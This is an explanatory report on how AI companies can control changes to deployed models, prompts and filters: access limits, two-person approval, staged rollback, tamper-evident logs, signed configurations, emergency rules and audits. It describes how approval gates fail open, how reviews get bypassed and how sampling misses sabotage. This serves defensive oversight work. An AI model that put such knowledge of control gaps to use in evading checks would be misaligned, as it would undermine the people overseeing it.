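If an executive's job description gives her the power to stop a release, the software that deploys changes has to enforce that power by waiting for her decision, or that of someone she has chosen. Software companies have long used such checks on ordinary code. They can also cover a model's weights, prompts, filters and settings, if the company keeps these in systems that can enforce the checks.

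### Limiting who can make a change

Least-privilege access means giving each person only the permissions their work requires, and only while they need them. For example, an engineer who needs to fix a live prompt might request access, give a reason, and get two hours on that prompt alone. In its nonbinding plans of October 2024, Anthropic described a similar process for model weights. Staff would use a hardware authentication device, write a justification and get an employee's approval before receiving temporary access with the fewest possible permissions.

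This reduces the number of people who could make an edit like the one to Grok in February 2025, but it doesn't stop a bad edit by someone who still has access. Shared accounts also undermine it, because the log then shows which account made a change but not who used it. In a data service that Jarmak runs, each request carries the identity of the person who made it, so an AI agent can't do anything its user couldn't. But work stops when that person lacks a permission that a shared account would have had. She suggests counting refused requests and timing how long staff take to resolve them, which would help a company notice limits that are too tight.

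### A second person's approval

SLSA's *Source* requirements are part of a public standard for protecting software from tampering. (SLSA stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts.) At the highest of four levels, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, which would normally include the copy of the code that the company releases. The system that stores the code enforces this, so a change with one approval cannot go in. Several details close loopholes:

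- The approval applies to the final version. An author can't get a harmless draft approved and then add a line.
- Approval in one place does not carry over to another. If a reviewer approves a prompt for a test chatbot, the public chatbot needs a new approval.
- The system must show reviewers clearly what the change would do.
- If someone switches the rule off, the record of continuous enforcement has to start again, so the lapse is visible later.

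This rule would have blocked the February edit to Grok if xAI had kept the prompt in a protected branch. It might not have blocked the May edit, because someone got around xAI's review, but it would have made the lapse easier to find.

SLSA accepts approval from any two trusted people and leaves the process to the organization that owns the code. Two engineers could approve each other's prompt edits without the accountable executive ever hearing about them. To connect approval to accountability, the company has to require that one of the two people has sign-off authority for that kind of change.

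SLSA counts only humans as trusted persons, so a change that a coding agent submits under its own identity would need two human reviewers. A company could exempt the agent, because SLSA allows a permanent exception for a "trusted robot", but its examples are simple programs, such as one that moves code from one place to another. If an engineer submits the agent's work under her own name, only one colleague has to review it, even if the engineer hasn't read it closely. At a company where AI writes most of the code, the choice among these options largely determines how many people look at each change.

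Companies also need to test whether the approval step works. Jarmak describes gates that "fail open", meaning they stop blocking changes when something they depend on breaks. One of her systems was supposed to require a reproducible failure before anyone could change the code, but it let changes through when a required program was missing. She recommends breaking one part of a gate at a time, in a contained environment, and then trying to push through changes that were rejected or whose approval has expired. If a rejected change goes live by any route, the gate has failed.

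### Gradual release and automatic rollback

A staged rollout limits the damage from faults that reviewers miss. The company first gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users and compares their results with everyone else's. It then expands the release to 10% of users and finally to all of them. If errors or complaints pass a limit set beforehand, software automatically restores the old version.

After Claude Code's problems in spring 2026, Anthropic promised to gradually roll out changes that could affect the model's intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. It also promised soak periods, in which a change stays at one stage long enough for slower faults to appear. InfoQ (2026) reported that the company's checks had failed partly because staff were using different builds from the public. Anthropic now wants more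 staff to use the exact public version.

A company with a popular product can quickly detect even a small drop in quality. Suppose the old prompt succeeds on 90% of tasks and the new one on 87%. The company needs about 1,800 tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Rare harms are much harder to find. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, a trial of 100,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no such case.

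Automatic rollback also responds only to what the company measures, and OpenAI had no measure of flattery when it tested its GPT-4o update on a small group. Rolling back one part can create a new problem, because the old code may never have run with the current prompt.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

In a tamper-evident log, each entry has a hash, a kind of checksum that also covers the hash of the entry before it:

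*h*ₙ = hash(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every later one. Anyone who wrote down yesterday's last hash can check whether earlier entries have changed since. An administrator who controls every copy could recalculate the whole chain, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the engineering team, such as an auditor.

SLSA requires a record of who changed a branch, when, and which version resulted. Companies may delete material only to meet legal or privacy requirements, and SLSA recommends requiring an administrator and at least one other trusted person for any deletion.

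A log is mainly useful for finding out afterward what happened, and only to people with the right to read it. It does not stop a bad change, and it misses any change made outside the systems it covers. If staff can edit a prompt through a web page that keeps no record, the log will be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it.

### Matching what runs to what someone approved

The change running on the servers may not be the one that was approved. For ordinary software, SLSA's build requirements address this by giving users evidence that nobody has tampered with a program and a way to trace it back to its source. Model signing applies the same idea to weights. The developer signs a hash of the approved weights with a secret key, and the servers load only weights that match the signed hash.

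For a chatbot, the signed record could list the hashes of the weights, prompt, filters, routing settings and code. At startup, each server would hash its own files and stop if any hash differed from the record. Because the approver would sign the whole configuration at once, two people would be less likely to separately approve parts that clash.

The record can reveal changes only in the parts of the system it covers. In July 2025 an update to Grok's code brought back old instructions. A record of every instruction the code could insert would have exposed the mismatch, but a record of only the published prompt would have missed it. Retrieved documents and stored memories also change after a server starts, so a check made only at startup would miss those changes. A match shows only that the approved version is running, not that the approval was wise or that the chip is calculating correctly.

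Anthropic has built something close to this for weights. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of its safety goals, the company reported a prototype that runs in its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* explains that the concern is a sophisticated attacker who might modify a model after training to sabotage the company's work or use the model for their own ends. While building the prototype, the company also began signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one very rare, harmless fault.

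### Emergency changes

Some fixes cannot wait for two approvals, so a company has to decide in advance who may skip the review, for how long, and who examines the change afterward. A workable rule might look like this:

1. The engineer on call may switch off a feature, or restore the last approved version, without asking anyone.
2. Anything new, such as a line added to the prompt, needs the agreement of a second person on call.
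3. A new change lasts at most 24 hours unless someone with sign-off authority approves it.
4. Someone who took no part in the change reviews it within a week and reports to the accountable executive.

The first step is more permissive than the second because someone has already tested and approved the version the engineer restores. New text is riskier because it has had neither check, and OpenAI's late-night edit to GPT-4o's prompt was new text. If the emergency fix disappears when the 24-hour limit ends, the original fault returns, so it is safer to switch the feature off until the approver decides.

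AI companies have published little about their emergency rules. The closest example comes from a goal Anthropic set for alignment assessments, its tests of how models tend to behave. For new internal deployments, the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary use before the assessment is complete. The company must then finish the assessment and seek another approval "within a reasonable period of time." The rule specifies who grants the exception and requires a second decision, but it sets no deadline. "Usually" also suggests that the exception was the normal procedure. Anthropic retired the goal in October 2026, so it is unclear whether the arrangement continues.

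Emergency changes are worth counting separately. If half of all prompt edits go through as emergencies, either the ordinary review is too slow or staff have learned to avoid it.

### Measuring the gap

A company can measure how far its practice has moved from its documents in four steps:

1. List every change route.
2. For each route, list the people and automated accounts that can use it alone, and test a few of those permissions.
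3. Count the changes that went live in a period, such as three months. The count should come from the live systems, because the approval queue leaves out whatever bypassed it.
4. Count how many of those changes someone with sign-off authority had approved beforehand, in their final form.

The second step measures what people could do without approval, and the last two measure what they actually did. If route *i* had *n*ᵢ changes, of which *a*ᵢ had approval, and each change on that route has weight *w*ᵢ, then

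approved share = Σ*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ ÷ Σ*w*ᵢ*n*ᵢ

All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Route | Changes | Approved beforehand | Share approved | Weight | Weighted changes | Weighted approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases | 4 | 4 | 100% | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Fine-tunes | 20 | 12 | 60% | 20 | 400 | 240 |
| Prompt edits | 200 | 40 | 20% | 2 | 400 | 80 |
| Code or configuration changes | 600 | 30 | 5% | 0.5 | 300 | 15 |
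| Total | 824 | 86 | 10.4% | | 1,300 | 535 |

If every change counts equally, the approved share is 86 of 824, or 10.4%, and code changes dominate because there are so many of them. With the weights in the table, one release counts as much as 100 code changes, and the share rises to 535 of 1,300, or 41.2%. Raising the weight of a prompt edit from 2 to 20 lowers the share to 25.6%.

The company has acted the same way in all three cases, but the result can range from 5%, the share for code, to 100%, the share for releases, depending on the weights. A company that chose its weights after seeing the counts could report almost any figure it liked. It should set them beforehand, preferably with someone outside the teams it is measuring, and publish the counts for each route beside the total.

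The weights should reflect how much harm a bad change on each route could do, which depends on how many people it reaches, how serious the effects are, and how long it takes to notice and reverse. Even sensible weights can mislead, because they are averages. For example, Anthropic's load-balancing change of August 2025 would have counted for half a point.

Delegation also affects the count. Suppose the executive had given a product lead written authority over the chatbot's tone and length, and the lead had approved 150 of the 160 prompt edits that the table lists as unapproved. Those edits would count as approved, and the unweighted share would be 28.6%. Part of a low score may therefore reflect sensible arrangements that nobody wrote down, which the company can easily fix by recording them.

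### What a sample can prove

Counting approvals is quick if the records are good, but checking that each one is genuine takes longer. An auditor can instead draw 100 changes at random from the full list. If a fraction *p* of all changes lacked approval, the chance of finding none in the sample is about

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

The chance of finding no unapproved change in a sample of 100 falls to 5% when the true rate, *p*, is 0.0295. An auditor who finds none can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3%. To lower that limit to 1%, she would need a sample of about 300 with no unapproved changes.

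A rate just under 3% would still mean about 24 unapproved changes among the 824. If there had been only one, perhaps an act of sabotage, the sample would have had a 12% chance of including it. Sampling can therefore reveal frequent lapses in approval, but it will probably miss a single act of sabotage. It can also miss the kinds of change that matter most, since 100 changes drawn from the whole list would include only two or three fine-tunes. The auditor should check all 24 releases and fine-tunes and sample the rest.

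### What companies have adopted, and what auditors can see

Public evidence of adoption is mostly plans and promises. Anthropic's 2024 plans mention SLSA as an example of a framework it might use, but don't commit to a level. Its roadmap sets a target date of January 1, 2027, for central logs of its AI development. Neither document includes a count of changes or approvals.

Customers can check some things themselves. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, during the trouble in spring 2026. She found that Claude had become more likely to start editing code before researching the problem. Anthropic's account did not confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms matched closely. She could detect a change from her records but could not identify who had made it.

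Outside evaluators had little more to go on in 2025. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that as of that December most had the same access as ordinary users. Their assessments were snapshots, and companies often updated a system without letting anyone reassess it. The paper warns of "configuration drift", in which a change to a filter, tool or routing rule makes an audit's findings out of date although the weights are the same. It proposes that audits lapse when such changes are large enough, and defines four levels of assurance:

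| Level | Length | What auditors could learn about changes | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Written policies and staff accounts, mostly for one system | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Release checklists, decision records, samples of logs; whether the tested model is the one in use | Anything outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
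| 3 | Several years | Continuous monitoring of changes, with access to any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs everywhere, plus unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates, and Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible. An audit of whether staff obtained the required approvals would need at least the second level, because auditors at the first rely largely on what the company tells them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a similar problem for a company's own auditors. If the company restricts their access, they may be able to judge only what a policy is meant to do, not whether it works.

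Access improved during 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, drew on evidence that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This is much more than the public gets, but it is still mostly documents and answers that the company supplied. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose earlier in development. It called for evaluators to have the same access as employees, partly because many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model.

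In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) says the team has six people, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

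Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can follow decisions about how models are built and deployed. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. With this access, they might be able to do the four-step count if the company's logs are complete. A result they published would be more useful than the company's own figure, particularly if they chose the weights.

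### What the checks cost

In the invented example, reviewing the 738 changes that went live without approval would take 123 hours at ten minutes each, or about three weeks of one person's work every quarter. Fixes would wait in the queue meanwhile, including some that were urgent to the people using the product even if the company did not classify them as emergencies. Written delegation and lighter rules for low-risk changes reduce the delay, but they also reduce scrutiny.

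Busy approvers may also approve changes without reading them. The approved share would then rise to 100% without giving anyone more control. Jarmak cites a 2022 study by Ben Green, who compared 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms with research on how people use such systems. Green concluded that people generally could not do what the policies required. Jarmak thinks code review is more likely to work, because a reviewer can read the exact change, run tests and delay it. A company can check how well its reviewers work by timing approvals and occasionally submitting a harmless test change that they should refuse.

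These checks offer little protection when the person at the top orders the change. A chief executive can tell two engineers to approve a prompt edit, or tell an administrator to alter the approval rule. The edit will then have valid signatures and count as approved in the company's figures. If Musk did order the July 2025 edits to Grok, a two-person rule would mainly have added two approvers' names to the record.

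The company can make such orders harder to hide by having approvers log who asked for a change and why, and by sending a copy of the log to its board or an outside auditor. Engineers may still leave out the chief executive's name if they fear for their jobs. Even if they include it, the board has to read the log and be willing to challenge the chief executive.
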